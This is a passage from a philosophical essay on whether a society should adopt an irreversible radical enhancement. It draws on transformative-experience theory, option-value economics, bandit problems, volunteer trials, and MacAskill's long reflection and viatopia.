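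Both points are true, but neither is quite what Paul means. Much of what voters lacked in 2016 was ordinary information about treaties, trade and the behaviour of politicians. A very good forecaster could in principle have given them that information, whereas nobody could have told Mary what red looks like. And a country can change its place in the world without changing most of its citizens' core preferences.

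The example does show how hard it is to say who makes a collective discovery, because the United Kingdom had no experience of its own beyond those of the people living there. The vote was 52% to 48%. Afterwards, a fisherman in Cornwall and a French nurse in London each found out what life outside the EU was like for them, and presumably their discoveries differed.

Paul's proposal works for one person's choice because the same person wants the discovery, makes sacrifices for it and gets it. In a society, a different person can do each of these. For example, a politician who approved the enhancement because he wanted to find out what humanity would become might die before it took effect.

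A society's lack of a single self also somewhat weakens the case for caution. A painter can refuse motherhood because she wants to remain who she is. If a society refuses enhancement to preserve its identity, its members may not agree on what that identity is. They can still name particular things they want to keep, such as a body of law or a style of music, so the problem is smaller for caution.

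Allen notes that policymakers dealing with climate change make transformative decisions for their citizens as well as themselves. Holding office may also be transformative, so a newly elected politician may come to want different policies from the ones she campaigned on. Allen suggests treating politicians with more compassion and giving them more flexibility. Compassion for an honest mistake seems right, but flexibility is harder to defend when the decision is irreversible, since the likelihood of honest mistakes is a reason to give politicians less discretion.

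Allen ends his summary by quoting Paul's advice about discovery, which he finds liberating. He offers it to individuals, such as someone who is nervous about standing for office because she can't predict what it would be like. It is good advice for her, but it would be alarming coming from a minister who was about to permanently change everyone's minds.

### Bostrom's argument for exploring

Humanity may have a reason to explore that doesn't depend on anyone's curiosity. Nick Bostrom gives one in his essay *Transhumanist Values* (2005), a defence of transhumanism, the view that people should be able to use technology to go beyond present human limits. The argument runs roughly as follows:

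1. The thoughts, feelings and activities open to human beings are probably a tiny part of what is possible. Chimpanzees cannot understand what it is like to be human, and humans may be just as unable to understand some better way of living.
2. Something is a value for a person if she would want to want it, were she perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. Bostrom takes this account of value from the philosopher David Lewis.
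3. A person can therefore already value something that she cannot yet conceive.
4. Some of what people now value may lie beyond anything their present bodies and brains allow.
5. So people have reason, by their own values, to make it possible to explore beyond those limits.

This is the strongest case for exploration at the scale of humanity, because it holds despite several of the differences between a person and a society. The value lies in what people find, so descendants who never lived the earlier way of life can share it, and nobody has to enjoy discovery for its own sake. Bostrom agrees with Agar that people should go by their present values, but he thinks those values may extend to things that nobody has experienced. A woman who loves mathematics might already have reason to want proofs too long for any human to hold in mind.

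The argument is much less useful for deciding about a particular offer. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I want to be a posthuman when I grow up*, argues that some posthuman ways of being would be very worthwhile and that becoming posthuman could be very good for humans. Both claims could be true even if the enhancement a society is offered would be a disaster. Ways of life beyond human reach presumably include some that are worse than any human life so far. Suppose there are a million such ways of life, and ten thousand are better than the best human life. There would be many good ones to find, but a society that adopted one at random would have only a 1% chance of getting one of the ten thousand.

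The second step also has a problem. Lewis's test depends on what a person would want if she knew the thing perfectly, but she may not be able to know enhanced life perfectly without living it, and living it would change what she wants. A human who becomes a vampire gets to know blood-drinking very well and wants to keep wanting it, but it doesn't follow that blood-drinking was one of her values all along.

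Bostrom could answer that some changes help a person see what she already cared about, while others replace it. That seems true, and people who come to love opera after years of listening often describe the first kind of change. But someone asked to accept an irreversible enhancement needs to know in advance which kind of change it will bring.

Bostrom attaches conditions that make his argument more cautious than it may look. The core value in his essay is the *opportunity* to explore, which people can decline. He requires global security, above all against catastrophes that would destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and wide access, so that the benefits do not go only to a small elite. He also requires technological progress, which makes exploration possible but does little to make it safe. He wants individuals to choose for themselves whether to use enhancements, and everyone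 to be willing to re-examine their assumptions.

In the running example, individual choice rules out both enhancing everybody now and banning enhancement permanently. It permits something like letting a few willing members go first. But the conditions can conflict. If access is so wide that nearly everyone accepts, a person who refuses may no longer be able to follow the news or hold a job, and then her choice is not very free. Individual choice also cannot protect someone whose parents enhanced her before birth.

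### Whether refusal also binds descendants

Wanting to explore does not by itself give anyone the authority to change other people. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks people alive today can shape the values of the distant future. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, Schliesser (2022) objects that MacAskill and the movement around him have claimed the authority to legislate for humanity without anyone's consent. He adds that most of the long-lasting values MacAskill uses as examples spread by conquest.

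Schliesser writes about people who want to improve the future. If good intentions don't give them authority over their descendants, curiosity certainly doesn't. A hundred people who want to know what enhanced life is like can usually find out without making everyone else live it too.

The usual reply is that refusal binds descendants as well. A permanent ban on enhancement would apply to people who never consented to it, some of whom might have had much better lives without the ban. The society also wouldn't be leaving its descendants' values alone, because every society shapes what its children will want, mostly through schools. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Morton's argument that elite universities turn students who had no wish to protect the elite into people with an interest in doing so. A society that had refused enhancement would probably raise children who approved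 of the refusal.

So appealing to what descendants will think cannot show that either policy is better. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of nudging people towards better choices, proposed that a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew objects that this test fails when the choice changes the person judging.

Marcus Arvan's proposal for individuals might do better here. He argues in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics that a person facing a transformative choice should act on principles that her present self and all her possible future selves could rationally endorse together. He thinks only moral principles of fairness meet this standard. The proposal seems to fit a society at least as well as a person, since fairness between people is a more familiar idea than fairness between selves. Enhanced and unenhanced descendants might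 disagree about which life is better, but both could perhaps accept a rule against forcing either life on adults who refuse it. But nobody knows what enhanced people would find fair.

The reply about binding descendants succeeds against a permanent ban but is much weaker against refusing for the time being. Jennifer Lackey makes a similar distinction about prison sentences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People often change in prison, and a judge who imposes life without parole prevents anyone from taking that change into account. A long sentence with regular reviews may last just as long, but it lets a later board act on what it has learned. A society that adopted an irreversible enhancement for everyone, or put refusal beyond the reach of any later vote, would make the same mistake as the judge, because its descendants could not change the decision in light of what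 they had learned.

In a society that refuses enhancement but keeps the law open to revision, people who die before the law changes will lose out if enhanced life would have been better, though their children will still be able to choose it.

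## What waiting is worth when only living teaches

A society that refuses enhancement for now may learn something before it decides again. In the 1970s, economists studying decisions about forests and wild land developed a method for calculating how much that chance to learn is worth.

### The hidden cost of acting now

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a planner who must either preserve or develop a piece of wilderness. She doesn't yet know how valuable the wilderness is, but she will know more later. If she preserves it now, she can still develop it then, but she can't undo development. Developing now therefore has a drawback beyond its ordinary costs, because it takes away her chance to act on better information. Arrow and Fisher called the value of keeping that chance quasi-option value.

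Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a similar problem, a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace each uncertain value with its average will make irreversible decisions more often than they should, even if they don't dislike risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, used averages this way.

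The society considering enhancement can make the same calculation if it fixes in advance the standard by which it will judge enhanced life. Suppose that, by this standard, the present way of life is worth 0 to each person. Enhanced life is worth 10 with probability 0.4 and −10 with probability 0.6, and whichever it is, it is the same for everyone. Then:

- Adopting now is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) = −2.
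- Waiting for full information is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4.
- Waiting and learning nothing is worth 0, less any cost of the delay.

A society that waits for full information adopts the new way of life only if the outcome would be good. Its expected advantage over a society that adopts now is 6, the 60% chance of a bad outcome multiplied by the loss of 10. If a society waits and learns nothing, adopting still has an expected value of −2, so it keeps its present life.

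In this example the society would refuse to adopt now even if it ignored the value of waiting to learn. That value matters more when adoption looks attractive. If the probabilities were reversed, adopting now would be worth 2, and a planner who looked only at averages would go ahead. But waiting for full information would be worth 6, so she would give up 4 by not waiting. She should still adopt at once if delay would lose more than 4. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that Arrow and Fisher claimed only that irreversibility reduces the benefits of acting, and never that people should avoid every irreversible act. The planner still weighs the reduced benefits against the costs as usual.

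The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, says that delay gains nothing if it cannot resolve the planner's ignorance. Quasi-option value, the gain from waiting to learn, varies a great deal from case to case. The chapter describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, where it justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than estimating the forests' ordinary benefits correctly. In a small survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the price people put on losing the chance to learn first was more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

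People seem to respond to the prospect of learning. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found strong laboratory support for Henry's prediction that someone who expects more information will take a more reversible position now. A preference for waiting can therefore be a sensible response to expected information rather than status quo bias.

### When acting produces the information

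In Arrow and Fisher's model, the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, pointed out that developing it sometimes produces the information. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. The prospect of learning is then a reason to drill some wells. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that the usual argument for caution can disappear when only an irreversible commitment yields new information, and illustrates this with the release of genetically modified organisms.

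Fisher and Hanemann accept the point but think such cases are less common than they look. For example, biologists can study the medicinal properties of rainforest plants without clearing the forest. They suggest asking whether development is the only way to get the information and, if so, how much development it takes.

For radical enhancement, the answer to the first question is mixed. Researchers could discover many physical side effects without enhancing anybody. But if Paul is right that only living a new life teaches what it is like, somebody has to live it before anyone can report on its lived value. Suppose that half of the 0.6 probability of a bad outcome comes from side effects that research would reveal, and the other half from enhanced life being bad in ways that only living it would reveal. If the research finds the side effects, the society refuses and gets 0. If it doesn't,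 the society adopts. Waiting for the research is then worth:

0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 1

This is better than the 0 it would get by learning nothing, and enough to turn a refusal into a cautious acceptance if the research finds no side effects. But it is far below the 4 that full information would be worth. No amount of laboratory work, or of the kind of thinking the long reflection proposes, would produce the other 3 unless it could replace living an enhanced life.

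### Letting a few people go first

Returning to the original example, in which research has revealed nothing, suppose that 1% of the society's members change irreversibly while everyone else waits for their verdict. If enhanced life is good by the fixed standard, the volunteers always endorse it. If it is bad, they endorse it with probability b, because the change may have altered what they care about, as the bite may have done to Paul's vampires. The others adopt the enhancement if the volunteers endorse it and refuse it if they don't. The plan is worth:

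0.99 × (0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × b × 10) + 0.01 × (−2) = 0.99(4 − 6b) − 0.02

The first part covers the 99% who wait. They gain 10 if enhanced life is good, and lose 10 if it is bad but the volunteers praise it anyway. The second part covers the volunteers, who change without knowing whether enhanced life is good. Each takes a bet with an expected value of −2, but because they are only 1% of the society, this lowers its average value by only 0.02.

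| b | Chance that a life the volunteers endorse is good | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.94 |
| 0.2 | 77% | 2.75 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 43% | −0.02, since the others should refuse anyway |

The trial is worth almost as much as full information if the volunteers never praise a bad life, but it loses three quarters of that value if they praise a bad life half the time. When b, the chance that they praise a bad life, is 2/3, a life they endorse is as likely to be bad as good. Above that, their praise is still weak evidence in favour of the new life, but it should not persuade the rest of society to adopt it, so a society that would refuse without a trial gains nothing by holding one. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, states the general principle that if a planner could not find out that her original decision was wrong,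 the prospect of learning should not affect it.

An optimistic society, with the probabilities reversed, would adopt without a trial, so only complaints could change its mind. Even when b is 0.9, letting 1% go first would be worth about 2.4, compared with 2 for adopting at once. The original, pessimistic society would benefit from doing the research before the trial. If the research could rule out half of the bad outcomes, as above, a trial with b at 0.5 would be worth about 2.5 instead of 0.97, because volunteers would be less likely to end up praising a bad life.

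The formula treats the volunteers as a group with a single verdict. If 1,000 volunteers living a bad life each decided independently, with a 90% chance of endorsing it, about 100 would complain. Since nobody in this example complains about a good life, everyone else would know straight away that the life was bad. A high rate of praise is therefore dangerous only when the change pushes everyone's judgement in the same direction, as the aliens' takeover does to the pod people. Recruiting more volunteers would not help in that case. In a real trial, some people would complain about even a very good life, so the society would have to guess how many complaints to expect.

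### How many have to go, and for how long

The example also assumes that 1% of the population is enough to produce a verdict. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that if a technology is harmful, the chance that anyone notices equals the share of society that has adopted it. When people notice no harm, the planner becomes more confident that there is none, though she may be wrong. Gans finds that it can be right to begin adopting a technology even when adoption is irreversible and is expected to do slightly more harm than good, because some adoption is the only way to learn.

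His assumption makes a trial of enhancement look much worse. With a 40% chance that enhanced life is good, more than a third of the population would have to change before the absence of reported harm could persuade the others to follow. The best trial that large would change half the population and be worth −0.5, so the society should not hold one. With a 45% chance, the same trial would be worth about 0.4, which fits Gans's finding about slightly bad bets, but half the population would have to change irreversibly for that small gain.

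In Gans's model, false reassurance becomes less likely as more people adopt a change, because together they notice more of its harms. But if a change makes everyone praise it, a large trial would be as misleading as a small one. A society therefore has some reason to run a larger trial if it worries about unnoticed harms, but not if it worries that the change will alter people's judgement.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a society that learns about a technology's risks over time and conclude that adoption should be gradual. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model people who learn about an irreversible technology both by using it more widely and by letting time pass, since some side effects take years to appear. They recommend that regulators cap how fast the technology can spread and adjust the cap as information comes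 in. This gives society the best worst-case guarantee, even if the firm that controls the technology knows more than the regulators or does not care enough about the harm.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also allow for new information that changes the meaning of old information. For example, a society might hear only praise from its volunteers for twenty years, then discover that the enhancement had removed their capacity for regret, and have to treat all that praise as almost worthless. It therefore has good reason to study how the enhancement affects judgement before relying on anyone's verdict.

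Gans favours faster adoption when people can reverse it, because a planner who discovers harm can stop, but this requires her to keep seeing it as harm. Suppose the whole society adopted a reversible enhancement, with b the same as before. If enhanced life turned out to be bad, people would go back only if they did not endorse it. Ignoring the time spent finding out, adoption would be worth 4 − 6b, which is close to the value of the small trial while b is low. When b is 1, nobody ever goes back, and the society loses 2 per person. With a trial by 1% of the population, people who had not changed would still make the decision, so the society could ignore the participants' praise and lose only 0.02.

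The society cannot estimate b by asking the volunteers whether their judgement is sound, since they would probably say yes even if it weren't. But before the change, each volunteer could write down what would count as failure, such as losing interest in her children, and the others could later check for themselves whether it had happened. These checks would cover only what outsiders can observe, so a life could pass all of them and still be bad to live.

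### Adding the value of discovery

The calculation so far gives no value to discovery for its own sake. Paul's proposal adds a revelation value, R, for everyone who changes, whether enhanced life turns out to be good or bad:

- Adopting now is worth −2 + R.
- Refusing permanently is worth 0.
- Waiting for full information is worth 0.4 × (10 + R) = 4 + 0.4R.

Adopting now is better than permanent refusal if R is more than 2, because the discovery is then worth more than the expected loss. But it is better than fully informed waiting only if R is more than 10. If enhanced life is good, adopting now and waiting have the same result, since everyone eventually changes and makes the discovery. If it is bad, people who adopted get R − 10 and people who waited get 0. So adopting now is better than waiting only if the discovery is worth living a life that one knows to be bad. The probability of a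 bad outcome doesn't affect this threshold, as long as there is some chance of one.

Few people are likely to be that curious, so revelation gives little reason to hurry when waiting would also reveal the truth. The threshold for R is lower if people lose something by waiting. If waiting lost the society a quarter of what it would gain by changing later, R would have to exceed about 7. If waiting taught nothing, the alternative would be worth 0 and the threshold would be 2.

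The assumption that R is the same in both outcomes favours adoption. If a bad change destroyed people's ability to understand what had happened, they would get R only when enhanced life was good. Adopting now would then beat refusal only if R were more than 5, and it could never beat fully informed waiting.

Revelation better explains why anyone would volunteer. By the fixed standard, each volunteer takes a bet worth −2, so someone with no interest in discovery would have to be very public-spirited to go first. Someone with an R of 5 would get 3 by going first, which is better than never changing. But if she let others go first and their verdict was reliable, she could expect 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 6. Everyone whose R is between 2 and 10 would rather change than refuse for good, but would prefer that somebody else went first. A society of moderately curious people might therefore wait forever, each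 hoping that a neighbour would volunteer.

Paying the missing 3 to each volunteer with an R of 5 would cost only 0.03 per member of the society, little compared with what the others might learn. But the payment would persuade people to take a bet that the society itself considered bad, and they could not change their minds later. It would be fairer to begin with people curious enough to volunteer without the money, if there were any.

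### The standard that has to stay fixed

All these results depend most on the standard the society fixed beforehand. Without it, a life that everyone endorsed could not count as bad. Suppose the society let enhanced people decide instead, so that any life they endorsed counted as 10 and any life they rejected counted as −10. They would endorse their life with probability 0.4 + 0.6b, so adopting now would be worth −2 + 12b. With b at 0.5, this is 4, compared with −2 under the fixed standard. With b at 1, it is 10, and the society should adopt at once because there would be nothing left to learn.

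If the people who change are more likely to praise a bad life, then by the fixed standard this therefore counts against a trial, but by their own standard it counts in favour of adoption. No trial can settle which standard to use, because its result means different things under each. This is the problem of two sets of preferences, and better information about enhanced life does not solve it.

In economics, *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets (1992)* argues that uncertainty about future preferences can be a powerful reason for conservation. A planner who finds a forest dull might still keep it because later generations may love it. Decisions about enhancement are harder because they help determine what later people will love.

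The fixed standard could be people's current preferences, a theory of what makes a life go well, or how good the life feels to the person living it. But any standard that the society refuses to revise has the same disadvantage. If the volunteers say the standard is wrong, the society will take this as a sign that the enhancement has distorted their judgement, when it might be the most important thing they have learned. A segregationist society that assessed racial equality by its own standard would have made this mistake.

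The society could allow for some chance that the volunteers are right and the standard is wrong. It would then act on their praise more readily, but it would still need a way to judge whether the volunteers or the standard was right. It could at least ask the volunteers for reasons that unchanged people could understand and check. A volunteer who pointed out an inconsistency in the old standard would deserve more attention than one who could say only that ordinary humans would never understand.

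### Exploration in bandit problems

Statisticians and computer scientists study the choice between trying new options and keeping to familiar ones through bandit problems, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler faces several machines and does not know how well each one pays. Every pull earns her something and teaches her about that machine. If she always plays the machine that has paid best so far, she may never find a better one. Many good strategies therefore add an exploration bonus to the estimated value of machines she has rarely tried. The bonus shrinks as she learns more about a machine, and exploring is worth less when she has few pulls left.

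The traveller with ten breakfasts left in Thailand has a bandit problem with two machines. Durian was equally likely to be worth 8 or 1 to her, or 4.5 on average. To measure the bonus for trying it, let v be the value of a familiar breakfast that would make her indifferent between trying durian first and eating the familiar food every day:

4.5 + 9 × (0.5 × 8 + 0.5v) = 10v

This gives a v of about 7.4. She should try durian unless her familiar breakfast is worth more than that, so the exploration bonus is about 2.9.

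A single person who accepts an irreversible enhancement gets no such bonus because, like the traveller on her last morning, she can't use what she learns. A society that lets 1% go first can use what it learns to decide for the other 99%. This is why the trial is worth 3.94 when b is 0, even though it is a bad bet for the people in it. The traveller has the same reason to explore on her earlier mornings.

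But the exploration bonus assumes that trying an option does not change the evaluator's values. The traveller rates durian and pineapple with the same palate, and the gambler counts her winnings in the same money whichever machine she plays. If one bite of durian made everyone love durian and hate pineapple, the traveller would rate it at 8 however it would have tasted to her old palate, and she would learn from breakfast only that durian has this effect. A gambler would have a similar problem if one machine could alter the meter that recorded her winnings. The more she explored, the more likely she would be to find that machine and keep playing it. A society that tried many ways of life and adopted the most praised one might likewise end up with whichever most reliably made people love it. That might also be the best one to live, but the society could not tell from the praise alone.

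## The long reflection and viatopia

Instead of relying on the praise of people who have already changed, a society could stop and work out what makes a life good before letting anyone change. The philosopher Toby Ord recommends something similar for humanity as a whole in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to human survival. His plan has three stages:

1. Humanity reaches existential security, meaning that the risk of extinction, or of some equally permanent disaster, is low and stays low.
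2. During the long reflection, people work out what is valuable and what they want the future to be like.
3. They then act on their conclusions and realize humanity's potential.

Ord thinks people should be confident about the broad shape of their aim before each step that could lock in much of the future, though he does not expect them to answer every question first. His examples of such steps include genetically improving human biology, so a society in the second stage would leave radical enhancement until later.

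The Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* gives several estimates of how long the reflection should last. Ord suggests centuries or more, Hilary Greaves and colleagues suggest perhaps tens of thousands of years, and William MacAskill has mentioned a million.

Suppose humanity will last for another million years at a constant population, and spends the first 10,000 reflecting. If enhanced life turns out to be better, humanity loses only 1% of the possible benefit by waiting. That is a small loss for avoiding a permanent mistake, but it falls entirely on the roughly 400 generations who live during the reflection. A woman born three centuries into it who longed to be enhanced would die without the chance, and so would her great-grandchildren.

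### An intermediate state

MacAskill helped to promote the long reflection but now treats it as one version of a broader idea. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, he uses "viatopia" for a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures. He thinks a society can improve its position before it knows which future to aim for, just as people lost in the wilderness can climb to higher ground and look around before they know where they should end up.

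MacAskill rejects two alternatives. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but many of the utopias people have designed since Plato now look dreadful, and he expects today's to look no better to our descendants. Others prefer to fix the most urgent problem and then the next, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. MacAskill sees a lot of merit in this but thinks it gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive at once. He expects that to happen with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human abilities in every field. People would then have to choose, for example, between speeding up AI to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to become wiser first.

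To describe a viatopia, MacAskill borrows an idea from John Rawls, who used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. *Societal* primary goods would help a society whatever future its members were aiming for. MacAskill's provisional list has five:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
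- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to gain from trade
- a very low risk of catastrophe

He adds some conditions that would help a society steer. It should keep many different futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and arrange its debates so that better arguments win over time. Its decision procedures should help people realize what they value, and its institutions should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

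Some of the goods on the list change what people want, so the list is less neutral between ways of life than it looks. Parfit's young socialist feared his inheritance because he thought it would destroy his ideals, so wealth was not something he wanted whatever his other aims. A society that became very rich before it began to reflect might already have lost values it would have wished to keep. MacAskill also counts intelligence among Rawls's primary goods. Agar could agree that everyone wants enough intelligence to manage their own affairs, but deny that most people have reason to want five times as much. A low risk of catastrophe is easier to defend as a neutral good, since hardly any way of life would survive a nuclear war.

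MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, argues that security is not enough. He imagines that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, and that if it does, the future will be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing the remaining risk would then add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. But this calculation requires a single scale for futures that nobody has lived. Two people could both accept the 10% figure and want opposite changes, because one thinks the best future is full of enhanced people and the other thinks it contains none.

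### Laws that expire

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) describes what people could do now to keep options open. MacAskill warns that he has not examined these ideas deeply and expects many to prove misguided.

One proposal is to make important new laws and global institutions explicitly temporary, so that they lapse after, say, 20 years unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson suggested a similar limit of 19 years to James Madison. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

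A ban on enhancement could expire in the same way. Its supporters would then need a majority to renew it, whereas opponents of an ordinary ban need a majority to repeal it. This protects descendants from a ban that most of them no longer support. But a deadlocked parliament would also let the ban lapse, which is a careless way to permit something irreversible. A time limit does much less to restrain adoption, because people enhanced under a 20-year licence would still be enhanced after it expired.

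MacAskill also wants to delay decisions about space. A country or company that seized resources elsewhere in the solar system could gain up to a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun, and could then outgrow all its rivals without fighting them. Almost all the resources humanity might ever use lie outside the solar system, and whoever claims them first may keep them. He suggests that new laws or treaties could require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system. Some restrictions could take effect only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of the Earth's.

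MacAskill's most ambitious suggestion is to slow the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems would rapidly improve AI. A country that slowed down alone might lose its lead, so each country has a reason to hurry even if all would prefer to go slowly. He is somewhat hopeful because leaders have much to lose from an economy that doubles every six months, and because rivals would probably notice if one of them sped up. They could cooperate step by step, for example by limiting how many power stations each builds in a year. A country with a large lead could also slow down at the crucial moment, but MacAskill admits that this could leave one group with enough power to rule everyone else.

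### Why the options may close soon

MacAskill wants these measures soon because he thinks people alive today may settle much of the future, whether or not they mean to. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. History has changed constantly so far, but it could still settle into a lasting state.

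Past rulers died, could not choose the values of the next generation, and could not build institutions that would reliably follow their wishes. MacAskill thinks technology could remove all three limits. For example, a dominant government could train an artificial general intelligence, a system roughly as capable as a person at any mental task, to enforce a constitution. The government could put the army and police under the system's control, keep copies of it in several places, and reload the original from time to time to check that its successors still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever judges disagreed about the American constitution.

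Two of MacAskill's other mechanisms are forms of enhancement. If people could design their children's preferences, a dictator could have citizens who sincerely loved him and would not need secret police. As with the vampires, an outsider could learn little about his rule from the citizens' praise. Even well-meaning parents might pass on their values too exactly. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on new generations growing up without too much pressure on their moral views.

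People might also modify themselves. A believer could make his faith immune to evidence, or choose to obey a teacher and to go on wanting to obey him. This would be a personally transformative choice that prevented any later one. It also raises a problem for Agar's view that a person should judge a change by the values she has now. Someone who accepts this view could conclude that she should fix those values forever, before anything can alter them. If everybody did so, their individual caution would lock in the values of the whole society.

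Lock-in can also begin with power that is secure for only a limited time. In MacAskill's example, the leaders of a world government secure their power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and use those to secure forty more. With a constant 10% chance of losing power in each period, they would have only a 35% chance of lasting ten periods. But if that risk started at 10% and halved with each period, they would have about an 81% chance of ruling forever.

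MacAskill has not shown that any of this will happen, since it relies on technologies that do not exist yet and on people who want to use them to entrench themselves. There is plenty of historical evidence of such ambitions. His argument supports postponing a decision that could be final, but it also supports protecting a society's institutions while it waits, because otherwise someone else may make the decision.

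### What reflection can find out

A society that reflected for 10,000 years without enhancing anyone would be like Mary in her black-and-white room. Its members could find contradictions in their values, check whether they preferred their present life only because they were used to it, and study the enhancement's effects on memory or lifespan, but they still would not know what enhanced life was like.

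Reflection could still help settle the standard for judging a trial's result, which the trial itself cannot settle. Imagine that after long debate a society agrees to score ways of life out of 100, with up to 70 points for health, relationships and other things outsiders can observe, and up to 30 for what the life is like to live. Its present life scores 50 and 20, for a total of 70. Researchers predict that enhanced life would score 60 on the observable part. The total for enhanced life could then be anything from 60 to 90, so the society still needs to know what that life is like.

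If the debate had instead concluded that lived value could add at most 10 points to the same observable scores, enhanced life would score at least 60 and present life at most 60. The society could then adopt the enhancement without knowing what enhanced life was like. Villiger would object that lived value has no such limit, and a life that was horrible to live should presumably score below zero. But philosophers can pursue this dispute without living an enhanced life, and its outcome determines how much anyone needs to learn by living one.

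Reflection would also change the people who reflected. Nobody has lived in a society that made the study of value its main activity for centuries, so nobody knows what that would be like either. Its children might grow up to love debate and look down on decisive action. Ullmann-Margalit would call this drifting, because it would happen in steps too small for anyone to notice. A society that began reflecting to protect its judgement from change might therefore still end up with a very different judgement.

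### Room to live differently

The long reflection, as Ord describes it, leaves little room for learning what only experience can teach. He lists genetic improvement and the freedom to adopt very different biological forms among the things that people should think hard about first. That caution makes sense for a change to all of humanity, but if it also rules out small trials, people lose the best source of evidence about how good such a life would be for those living it.

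Viatopia is more flexible than the long reflection. MacAskill describes it in *Better Futures* as a state in which many different moral points of view can flourish. This does not guarantee that different ways of life can flourish too, since people could be free to argue for enhancement without being free to undergo it. His earlier idea of a morally exploratory world goes further toward allowing people to try new ways of life. The definition of viatopia does not forbid trials, because a few volunteers who change irreversibly close their own options but leave society's open. However, his conditions for steering do not mention trials, and a society could meet all of them without learning what any new way of life was like.

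Adding such a condition would conflict somewhat with the demand for stability. People who had become much more intelligent might persuade everyone else to follow them, or might take over. A viatopia that allowed trials would need institutions strong enough to contain the participants, and people would have to build those institutions before knowing what the participants could do.

### Which reflecting self to trust

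MacAskill often writes as though there is a correct moral view for reflection to discover, but he notes that people who reject objective values can ask what they would prefer after some ideal process of reflection. Idealizing subjectivism holds that those preferences determine what is valuable for a person. This view resembles the account that Bostrom takes from David Lewis, and it explains ordinary mistakes well. For example, a woman who treasures a painting because she thinks her grandmother made it would stop treasuring it if she knew it was a forgery.

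It is much less clear what the ideal process should be. If nothing is valuable independently of the process, nobody can choose a process on the grounds that it tends to give the right answer. Giving the woman full information is not as neutral as it seems, because full information about enhanced life includes knowing what that life is like. An adviser with that knowledge would already have been changed by it, and her advice would be as hard to interpret as the vampires'.

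The order of her experiences could matter too. One ideal version of the woman might live an ordinary life first, then an enhanced one, and find that she could never go back. Another might start with the enhanced life, then try an ordinary one and love how restful it was. The two would disagree even though both had all the information.

Someone choosing a process of reflection could pick the one she now trusts most, but that would put her present opinions about reflection beyond criticism, even though they may be as confused as her others. A zealot who trusted only a process that never questioned his scripture would be right by definition. She could instead pick the process her ideal self would endorse, but she would need to know which ideal self to ask. A vampire, for example, would endorse the process that made her a vampire. A longer process with more advisers checking every step would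 not help for long, because someone could always propose a longer one.

If most reasonable ways of reflecting lead to similar conclusions, it hardly matters which one a person chooses, but nobody has shown that they do. She may not need complete agreement. For example, if 95 out of 100 plausible ideal selves rejected a drug that made people obedient, but the 100 split evenly on radical enhancement, she would have good reason to refuse the drug and no verdict on the enhancement. A society could likewise use reflection to rule out terrible futures, even if it never identified the best one.

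She would have to decide about the enhancement herself. She could treat the hundred selves as advisers whom she is free to overrule, even when they are unanimous, and commit herself to one side in something like Chang's sense. If all hundred told her that her marriage was worthless, she might reasonably conclude that reflection had taken something from them. Reflection has the most to offer people who are unsure what they value, but it can make people stop loving something they already love.

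### Security may require the decision

Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson doubt that Ord's stages can happen in order. According to the EA Forum entry's summary of their objection, eliminating nearly all existential risk would almost certainly require large, irreversible decisions about space, global government and cognitive enhancement. Those are the decisions that humanity is supposed to make through the long reflection.

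This is a serious problem for a society considering radical enhancement. If Persson and Savulescu are right that humanity needs moral enhancement, people would have to enhance themselves to reach security. Enhanced people would then debate whether enhancement was a good idea, and they would probably think it was.

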